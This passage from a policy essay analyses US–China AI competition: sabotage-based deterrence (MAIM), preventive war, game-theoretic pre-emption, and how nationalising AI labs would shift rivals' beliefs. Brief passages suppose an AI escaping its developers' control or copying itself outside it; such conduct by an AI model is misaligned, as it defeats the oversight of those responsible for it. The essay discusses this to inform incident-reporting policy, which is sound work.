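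A project that escaped attack would face two more dangers. An AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also threaten the United States if its developers lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that only very rapid progress could bring a decisive advantage, and that control is theoretically hardest during such progress. If the developers kept control, the people in charge of the system might become too powerful for American democracy to restrain. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments should prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to race.

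This is a strong reply to anyone who is certain that superintelligence means dominance, but a weaker one to someone who thinks dominance is merely possible. An American official who saw a 20% chance of a decisive advantage could reasonably fund a state programme as insurance. A Chinese leader who saw the same chance would not start a war in the example above, where attacking at a cost of 0.2 requires a chance above 50%. Racing takes less conviction than attacking, so an American state programme could provoke a faster Chinese programme without provoking a strike.

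### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could prevent a race. Its proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state would not try to achieve AI dominance, because it would expect rivals to sabotage its project. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in training runs and escalate to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres.

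Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They think a huge national effort would be easy to see and would invite attacks that would stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. Protecting them would also take time and money that a country in a race would rather spend on its models.

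If MAIM worked, it would reduce both racing and the chance that anyone gained dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence slows both sides down, while a race speeds them up. Barnett and Scher think threats of sabotage might become normal without anyone planning it, but they say the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt the other's work.

Critics doubt that governments could do either reliably. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare AI with nuclear deterrence, which they think works partly because the victim of a launch can see the missiles coming, knows who fired them and can be confident that its own weapons will survive to retaliate. AI improves in small steps, so it may never be obvious when a rival should act. A government could also hide its data centres, train a model across several sites or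 rebuild what its enemy destroyed.

The threat of sabotage may not be credible either, because the target could deter it. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which the United States might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised related objections soon after the proposal appeared, and Mazarr restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other with growing suspicion, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also thinks MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Peace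 then depended on neither superpower being able to escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both countries being able to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, so critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. A saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the fear of sabotage can restrain a developer even if it does not know which rival to blame. They also propose drawing a red line at a large number of AI systems designing the next generation without human researchers. They say that in most projections, rivals would have months or years to interrupt this process before it produces superintelligence.

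Their point about attribution holds only if the developer recognises the sabotage. A training run that fails for no apparent reason slows the project, but the developer gets no warning to stop. A clearer warning also makes retaliation easier. The red line has a similar weakness, because rivals would have to know what AI systems were doing inside a data centre. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that such knowledge is harder to get than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* treats rivals' ability to detect dangerous progress, and to interrupt it early enough to matter, as a basic requirement.

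Hendrycks and Khoja reply more effectively that many of these dangers would exist without MAIM. Governments that feared a rival's superintelligence would consider sabotage even without a doctrine for it, and discussing red lines beforehand might prevent some mistakes. They add that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might choose war if they lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leader's work. This is a good argument for talks about sabotage, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined government from racing.

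### The sabotage of Iran's enrichment programme

Hendrycks and Khoja compare AI sabotage to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. In late 2009 and early 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. Researchers widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted responsibility.

Within months, Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 installed centrifuges. Its total production of enriched uranium kept growing during 2010, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet clearly did not deter this expansion, though it may not have caused it either, because Iran had always planned a much larger plant.

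The nuclear agreement of 2015 had a greater effect than the worm, cutting the number of installed centrifuges to about 6,000 and giving inspectors more access. The United States left in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year. In April 2021 an explosion at Natanz cut power to the centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and announced within days that it would enrich uranium to 60%, the highest level it had attempted and close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

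Covert sabotage therefore delayed Iran's nuclear programme without persuading Iran to stop, and its opponents eventually bombed it. That programme was also an easier target than a Chinese or American AI programme would be, because Iran was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But a short delay could matter more in AI. If the leading American models are only 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei estimated, sabotage that set the United States back six months could remove much or all of its lead.

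The Iranian case shows that a determined government can keep paying for repairs. A company that lost a tenth of its most important equipment to a foreign attack would also have to persuade its investors and insurers to continue. Iran's programme belonged to the state throughout, however, so the case does not compare state with private ownership.

### Would a rival really go to war?

Several researchers think preventive war over AI is unlikely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, argues that the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will transform economic and military power and that the first country to get it will keep its advantage. Leaders would also have to expect an attack to succeed with consequences they could accept. Burdette and Demelash doubt that all these conditions would be met at the same time.

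Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that the Chinese government might not want to stop American progress. It might let American developers find out what works, then copy their methods and put them to use faster. An attack would interrupt research that China hoped to exploit, so spying would be more useful than sabotage.

Fearon, whose 1995 article explained how power shifts cause war, argues in the same collection that AI would not shift power enough to justify a war. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its bombs make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon therefore thinks even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear rival.

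To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the attack would have about a 37% chance of success. A country that feared missile defences could instead deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them across the border.

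In the test for preventive attack, Fearon expects c to stay high and the later share to fall very little. His argument is persuasive about conquest, but states also compete over trade, technology and influence over smaller countries. He accepts that new threats to nuclear forces could lead states to build more weapons and adopt riskier ways of controlling them. AI could therefore intensify a nuclear arms race even if it never made a successful first strike possible. A government that disagreed with Fearon might also still attack.

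Kreps favours faster development because she fears the uncertain period before AGI. She compares it to the early nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unsure of each other's abilities and limits and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks governments could use AGI to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid some misunderstandings.

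Her argument depends not only on speed but also on rivals being able to observe some signs of progress, such as published test results and computing power in use. A government in a race has good reasons to hide these. She also assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, expected computers to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If his forecast is more accurate, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and hurrying would shorten it only slightly while leaving less time for safety work.

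Kreps does identify one way private development could make war more likely. Companies follow their own timetables, so a foreign government may mistake a commercial decision for an official signal. A state programme would remove that confusion, but it would not help much if it stopped publishing the evidence rivals use to follow its progress.

### A model of pre-emption

A state can also pre-empt a rival without a military attack. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models a race in which pre-emption means deploying AGI first, and concludes that two rational competitors may deploy it even when each expects to lose by doing so.

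The competitors are identical, and the first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and gives that competitor a benefit V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are:

- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a competitor goes first or second, so it cancels out when the competitor compares the two. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

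For example, let I be 10, π be 0.8 and D be 100. Each competitor wants to deploy first once V reaches 12.5, but deployment is not worthwhile in expectation until V reaches 37.5. A worse potential catastrophe widens the suicide region. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the upper threshold would rise to 62.5 and the lower one would stay at 12.5.

The problem gets worse when a competitor wrongly believes that its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts the chances at 80% and 75%, the value at which it wants to go first falls from 12.5 to 6.25. Tan finds this attitude among the leaders of AI companies, who have justified joining the race by citing their own concern for safety. Officials running a state programme could easily think the same way about a foreign government.

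The result depends on what each competitor expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If there is instead a 50% chance that the rival would also wait, leaving both with a payoff of 0, the first threshold in the example rises from 12.5 to 25 and the size of the catastrophe matters again. The probability of catastrophe matters even under Tan's assumptions, because the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20 if the chance of a safe outcome falls from 80% to 50%.

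Other models give more hopeful results. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that two states could sustain cooperation if they chose before the race began and feared a disaster more than they valued coming first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, both states can pause when they fear catastrophe enough.

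Tan proposes two ways to shrink the suicide region. A regulator could make developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Or the winner could share the benefits, and in the example, giving the loser 40% of them would eliminate the region. Nationalisation would make the deposit less useful, because a government can demand one from a company more easily than anyone can demand one from a superpower. A promise between governments to share the benefits would be hard to enforce, like the windfall pledge.

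### What state ownership would change

A foreign government also has reason to fear private companies if they are close to superintelligence. Private ownership does not protect data centres from attack during a war. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Nationalisation would still change a rival state's calculation in several ways.

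Nationalising AI research would make the programme a clearer military target. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use AGI developed by a private laboratory, and would then have less to fear from an American company's success. Nationalisation would remove that doubt and so lower the share they expected to keep.

State ownership could also strengthen the claim that an attack on AI research means war. Governments have often treated cyberattacks on companies as less than acts of war. The United States answered North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures with sanctions, and a rival might expect a harsher response to the sabotage of a national defence programme. But state ownership does not guarantee a harsher response. The United States responded no more strongly when hackers linked to China stole the records of more than 20 million people from a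 federal personnel agency, although that was espionage and not sabotage. A president could also declare, without nationalising AI laboratories, that an attack on them would count as an attack on the country. However, a firm public commitment to retaliate could turn a minor or misattributed incident into a war.

Nationalisation would reduce the number of targets only if the government also moved the work to fewer sites, because a change of ownership leaves the data centres where they are. Moving the most important training to a few secure sites would make it easier to guard, but a rival would need to hit fewer places. If a programme's computing power were spread evenly over 100 sites, an attacker would have to destroy 50 of them to halve it, but only five if the programme used ten sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,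 2026) recommends making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient, which is easier with spare capacity in many places. A state programme could be designed that way, but the usual reason for a merger is to pool computing power.

Governments can also provide better defences than companies, including counter-intelligence and air defence. Good protection against hackers would prevent many attacks. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if other ways of sabotaging AI projects became very hard, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be much more dangerous than a contest between hackers.

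Building the defences creates its own commitment problem. If a government announced that it would move its AI programme into protected sites within a year, a rival considering sabotage would know that its chances of success would soon fall, and it might attack during that year even if it would otherwise have waited. A government could reduce this danger by improving security at existing laboratories before announcing a takeover.

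These effects can make an attack more or less attractive, depending on what the rival already believed about private companies. Suppose the rival has a share of 0.5 and is considering a limited strike to preserve it. The benefit of the strike is its chance of success multiplied by the loss it would prevent. If the rival expects its share to fall to 0.3 after private companies succeed, and a strike on them has a 60% chance of success, the benefit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If striking would also do the rival harm equal to 0.15, it would not attack.

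Now suppose a takeover lowers the rival's expected share to 0.1, while better defences reduce a strike's chance of success to 40%. The benefit of a strike rises to 0.16, so the rival attacks if its expected loss from striking is still 0.15. It holds back if the threat of war has raised that loss to 0.2.

A rival that already saw the companies as tools of the American state would have expected a share of 0.1 even without a takeover, so the benefit of striking the private companies would have been 0.24, above the cost of 0.15. Nationalisation would reduce that benefit to 0.16 by improving the defences, and a rise in the cost to 0.2 would be enough to prevent the attack.

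## What state control would change between the United States and China

The effect of a takeover depends on how much control each government already has over its AI companies, and on how much its rival thinks it has. By late 2026 both governments had considerable influence over their countries' leading laboratories, though neither owned them.

### American control in late 2026

Formally, the US government can see unreleased models only if companies agree. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results and report large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His June 2026 order invites companies to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before release, for classified testing with protection for company secrets. It creates no licensing requirement, so it belongs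 at visibility, the lowest rung of the ladder of control.

In practice the government has gone further. According to the Cairo Review, several AI executives now believe that officials expect early access and constant consultation before any major launch. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. That puts Washington on the second rung, permission, though without a settled procedure. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a decision about Fable 5. Amazon's cloud business, which hosted the model, reportedly raised the alarm.

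The US government and private AI companies are also partly integrated. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use private companies' models, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA) to help with cyber operations against China. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company could still refuse some military uses, but not that it could do so without consequences.

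Discussion of government ownership has mainly concerned minority stakes. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, without a seat on the board, and in June 2026 Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI laboratories. OpenAI has reportedly proposed a stake of 5%. Whether a stake of that size would bring the government real influence or only dividends would depend on the rights attached to it. In 2021 Chinese state bodies bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Even a stake without votes could affect racing, because a government that shared in a laboratory's profits would lose money by slowing it down.

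Two other developments suggest that officials are preparing for more control. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, which the Cairo Review interprets as early contingency planning. The Washington Examiner reported that in October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not imply a project to build superintelligence, though a foreign analyst might still notice that an intelligence chief leads the task force.

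According to the Cairo Review, a formal takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust law and the constitution that the government could not resolve quickly. The review names four events that might make it try anyway:

- A model might gain widely recognised dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology.
- Officials might learn of a major training run too late to evaluate the model.
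- The armed forces might come to depend on private models and demand guaranteed access.
- China might make a breakthrough, or appear to combine its best models with military systems in a threatening way.

An American takeover of AI research would be mainly a move against China only if a Chinese advance prompted it. But a president might well cite China whatever the reason, because Congress would more readily accept competition with Beijing as a justification than the government's failure to notice a training run.

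### Steering without seizure in China

China's government has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, so it has less need to own them. The Cairo Review calls China's approach state steering. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass security assessments and register their models. Officials can also influence companies through cybersecurity reviews, data rules and informal instructions. Company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party branches to operate inside them, so the party can influence firms without owning shares.

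The Chinese state also influences companies by supplying what they need. The body that supervises China's central state-owned enterprises is pressing them to build more computing capacity and support AI projects across industry. The current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power, evaluation of models, and a national system to monitor and allocate computing resources. A private laboratory short of chips has a strong reason to work on what officials want if that gets it access to more computing power.

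A formal takeover could damage the companies that Beijing relies on. Chinese AI depends on young engineers, rival firms in several cities, open research, and customers at home and abroad. If a laboratory had to report to a bureaucracy before trying a new idea, its best researchers might leave and its work might slow, even with more computing power. The Cairo Review finds evidence of this concern in Chinese policy documents, which discuss pay, recruitment, and movement between companies and research institutes. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the private sector's place in the economy.

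This argument is plausible but hard to test. China has built high-speed railways and a space station through state organisations, and its state-owned telecoms companies train large AI models, so public ownership does not rule out technical success there. But private firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot produced the models that made Chinese AI internationally competitive, and Beijing would take a considerable risk by changing how they work.

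The two countries occupy roughly these positions:

| Form of control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Voluntary testing before release | Compulsory assessment and registration of public services |
| Permission | No general licence, but officials forced two models off the market | Officials can refuse registration |
| Integration | Classified use, and company engineers at the NSA | State computing power, procurement and industrial plans |
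| Ownership | A stake in Intel, and talk of stakes in AI laboratories | Small stakes with special rights in some technology firms |

China has more control over which models reach the public, but the United States may have closer links between its best laboratories and its security agencies. The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese laboratories have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. American officials dispute this. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The claim does not show how much help DeepSeek gave, and the Chinese army could use the company's published models without its cooperation.

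### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Nationalising American AI research could push China into a race to superintelligence only if China was not already in one. The Chinese government may want to build superintelligence first, or it may mainly want to use AI throughout its economy.

Chinese economic policy supports the second reading. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes the use of AI in factories, services, public administration and laboratories. In August 2025 the State Council set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets suggest that China expects to benefit from ordinary AI products rather than from a single decisive future system, although a large country can pursue both.

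In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. A secret programme would leave little public evidence, but it would need large numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce in China, and it would have to take some of the country's best engineers away from companies where colleagues would notice their absence.

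The evidence on the other side comes largely from companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's aim. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed.

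A chief executive's ambitions are weak evidence of what a government wants. Sam Altman's plans for OpenAI did not prove that the US government wanted superintelligence, and Wu's goal for Alibaba should be treated the same way. However, the Chinese government could have told Alibaba to drop the goal and apparently did not. The most likely explanation is that officials are happy for companies to pursue advanced models as long as those companies also make useful products.

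China might also be concentrating on everyday uses because it lacks the chips for anything else, in which case its aims could change once it had enough. American chip sales offer a partial test. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chip industry (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). A government that expected the race to end within two years would probably want every H200 it could get. Ordering few makes more sense for one that expects a long competition and fears dependence on American suppliers.

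Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, which gave him a reason to present Chinese progress this way. He also estimated that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind". The small number of orders might reflect the licence conditions as well as Chinese preferences. A country that is in no hurry to build superintelligence may still care about it.

On balance, public evidence suggests that Beijing's priority in 2025 and 2026 has been to spread AI through the economy and reduce its dependence on foreign technology, although some Chinese companies aim for superintelligence. That priority could change. The Cairo Review lists an American or allied laboratory crossing a dangerous capability threshold among the events most likely to make Beijing tighten its control of Chinese companies.

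### What the leaders say

Rendall and colleagues quote two statements Trump made in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a promise that the United States would keep its lead over China. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. Bloomberg quoted Trump as telling the other leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

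Chinese officials use more cooperative language. On 16 November, when a reporter asked about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service).

Mao's answer deserves the same scepticism as an American promise to serve all humanity. Export controls and supply-chain alliances are meant to hold China back, so it would benefit from open access whatever its long-term aims. Xi's call for human control is also easy to make, because a one-party state has its own reasons to control powerful technology.

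### The September agreement

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. Their negotiators discussed it at trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. During the visit, from 23 to 25 September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

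The two governments published almost identical descriptions of the AI agreement, except for the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text still called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is harmless in a press release, but it could cause trouble in a rule about incidents, because the two governments would need to know whether the rule covered every AI system or only the most powerful.

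Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each country would tell the other. According to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, people involved on the Chinese side hoped to agree next on shared grades of risk, including a definition of a serious loss of control. They also wanted to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what would happen if it failed to report. They wanted more countries to take part in AI governance as well.

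American aims overlapped with these. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Exchanging testing methods would not slow either country down, so it was compatible with both positions.

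It is unclear whether the dialogue met as planned. In October, the Chinese foreign ministry declined to give a date. Bessent expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November to "advance" the dialogue, which may not have meant holding a session. Five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November. The article, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is also unclear whether the governments have settled any of the definitions and reporting rules that Yuyuan Tantian listed.

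### The understanding on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The understanding he described went further than an agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

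Under Bessent's account, a human would count as involved whether they chose each target or approved a whole campaign that AI had planned. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an inspector who watched an officer press a button could not tell whether the officer had exercised any judgement.

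Bessent also said that competition would not affect the understanding, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. So within a week the United States agreed to a limit on military use of AI and made it harder for China to develop AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

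None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. In the middle of the year, the Cairo Review had predicted that the two countries would reach narrow understandings about catastrophic risks while the main competition continued. The agreements could still reduce the risk of war, because a government that receives a prompt explanation of an accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

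### What nationalisation would do to these agreements

The understanding on military decisions hardly depends on who owns the laboratories, because both governments already command their own armed forces. The incident channel depends on it more, because the US government can report only the incidents it knows about, and many would happen inside private companies. Rendall and colleagues cite an August 2026 investigation into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and the software company Hugging Face. If something similar happened during a secret training run, American officials might learn of it only after the company had decided what to tell them.

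If an AI model escaped, a US government that owned the laboratory could demand the facts at once and pass them to Beijing the same day. But it would also have more reason to hide the escape, because reporting it would mean admitting the government's own failure instead of a company's, and perhaps revealing a classified capability. China has faced this conflict of interest in other fields, as its slow disclosure of the SARS outbreak in 2003 showed, and the United States would face more of it if it took over its laboratories.

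Nationalisation might help more if the United States and China first set up a channel for reporting accidents. While the laboratories were still private, the two governments could agree to tell each other about any model that copied itself outside its developer's control. A later state programme would inherit a clear obligation, and silence after a visible accident would count as a breach. If Washington nationalised the laboratories first, Beijing might suspect that American negotiators were defining reportable accidents in a way that protected their own programme.

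### What Beijing would learn from an American takeover

According to the Cairo Review, many Chinese analysts already see American laboratories as part of a national-security effort. They point to Anthropic's engineers at the NSA and to its dispute with the Pentagon, which they take as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override its own demands. The restriction on Fable 5 probably strengthened this view, as did the appointment of a former NSA director to OpenAI's board and American executives comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

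If Chinese officials are nearly sure that American AI companies already do what Washington wants, they would learn little from a formal takeover about who controls the models. Suppose they rate the threat from a model at 1 if Washington controls it and at 0.4 if an independent company does. If they are 80% sure that the companies already do what Washington wants, they see a threat of 0.88, and a takeover raises it by 14%, to 1. If they are only 30% sure, they see a threat of 0.58, and a takeover raises it by 72%.

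An American takeover of AI research would be expensive, legally risky and politically difficult, so Chinese officials would ask why Washington had thought it worthwhile. They might suspect that American officials had seen something in classified tests of unreleased models. Suppose Beijing thought there was a 10% chance that an American laboratory had made a secret breakthrough, and believed that Washington would nationalise with a probability of 30% after a breakthrough and 3% without one. The takeover would then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough to 53%.

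A takeover with an obvious domestic cause would be less alarming. If a financial crash had left the laboratories close to bankruptcy, the chance of nationalisation without a breakthrough might be 15% instead of 3%, and Beijing's estimate of the chance that a breakthrough had occurred would rise only to 18%. Taking control gradually, with a public explanation for each step, also gives a rival less reason to think that something has suddenly changed. But it gives the rival time to conclude that the companies are no longer independent, which is roughly what has happened since 2023.

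A formal takeover would also end public disagreements. When Anthropic challenges the Pentagon in court, or employees protest against military work, Chinese analysts learn something about what the government wants and who objects. They may dismiss these disputes as unimportant, but they would have even less information if everyone involved worked for the state.

### What Washington would learn from a Chinese takeover

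Many American analysts also assume that China's private laboratories are nationalised in all but name. They would learn little about control if Beijing formally took over DeepSeek. But Beijing has many other ways to direct a company, so they would have good reason to wonder why those had failed. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would tighten licensing, control computing power or bring in a state-owned partner long before it seized a company.

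The review's possible reasons include a laboratory that resisted official guidance, a serious accident or political incident, a crisis over Taiwan, an American breakthrough, and loss of control over computing power because companies were using foreign data centres. An accident would call for help or at least patience from Washington, whereas preparation for a war over Taiwan would call for military readiness. American officials might have to choose a response before they knew which it was. Beijing could use the incident channel to explain an accident, which would help if Washington believed the explanation.

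The takeover might also weaken Chinese AI. If researchers left and development slowed, the United States would have less to fear from China's most advanced models. American politicians would probably still treat the takeover as an escalation, because they would see it immediately, while the loss of talent might take a year to show up in worse models. The United States might therefore respond by speeding up its own AI development, even though the takeover had slowed China's.

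### A takeover to win and a takeover to slow down

If an American president announced that the government was taking over the laboratories to win the AI race, the government would gain the means to pursue that aim. This would matter more to Beijing than hearing the aim restated, since Trump has already declared it many times. The announcement would also discredit Chinese officials who had argued that American talk of a race was mostly salesmanship. If Beijing's priority is still to spread AI through its economy, this is the announcement most likely to change it.

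A takeover meant to slow development would contradict the president's earlier statements, so it would be more informative to Chinese officials than a takeover meant to win, provided that actions followed. Suspicion that is already high also has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose Chinese officials are 80% sure that Washington seeks dominance. If they think a government seeking dominance has a 10% chance of nationalising and then halting its largest training runs, and any other government has a 60% chance, seeing the runs stop would lower their estimate to 40%. If they think the chances of announcing a takeover to win are 60% for a government seeking dominance and 20% for any other, that announcement would raise their estimate only to 92%.

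Beijing might still struggle to confirm that the training had stopped, though it could see halted construction at data centres and cancelled chip orders. If the American government kept selling its existing models, foreign users could also see that those models were not improving.

China's response would also depend on its own aims:

| | American takeover to win | American takeover to slow down |
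|---|---|---|
| **China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy** | Beijing may adopt superintelligence as a goal, so racing rises most | Beijing can match the slowdown at little cost |
| **China already wants superintelligence first** | Beijing speeds up if it has the chips | Beijing may use the pause to catch up unless the two countries agree on limits |

The public evidence puts China closer to the first row, where the announced purpose makes the biggest difference. But an American president could not be sure of this, and being wrong would have serious consequences. The American lead is only 6 to 12 months, so a year-long pause could put China ahead. Opponents would say so, and they could cite Bessent's argument that the lead is the best defence against Chinese models. The president would be much more likely to succeed if Beijing had already agreed to slow down too.

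China could keep an agreement to stop training more capable AI models without nationalising anything. It could refuse to register such models for public use, and use its influence over computing power to stop companies from training them. The United States has no equivalent law, so unless Congress passed one, nationalisation would help it carry out the agreement more than it would help China. A president who chose nationalisation could tell Beijing in advance, through the new dialogue or at a leaders' meeting, and explain how both countries would know that the training had stopped.
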